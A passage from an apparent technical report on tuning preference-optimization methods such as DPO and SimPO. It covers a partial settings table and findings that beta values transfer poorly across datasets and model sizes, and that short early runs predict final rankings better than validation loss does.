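| One epoch | The same runs | Fixed in advance |
| SimPO, $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$ | The same study | Taken over for Llama 3.1 8B, tested on Mistral 7B |
| Separate SFT stage, no SFT term afterwards | ORPO and ASFT on Llama 3.1 8B, in the same study | Tested |
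| $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, IPO and SimPO, three epochs | GSM8K runs by Li | Fixed in advance |

The tested values of $\beta$ for DPO are well below the 0.1 of earlier recipes, but they aren't a safe default. Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of their settings on UltraFeedback, keeping the same SFT models. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the setting that had worked best on the Olmo data was the worst of the nine. Moving a setting between model sizes could fail just as badly, as the best setting at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these reversals may be noise, but they are large enough to make borrowing a setting risky.

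Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave, on average, a result about halfway between the best and the worst. Short runs on the target model were a better guide. After 600 steps, about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led at that point also finished best. Using short runs reduces the compute needed for equal tuning, but a ranking taken so early could miss a safeguard whose main benefit comes late in training.
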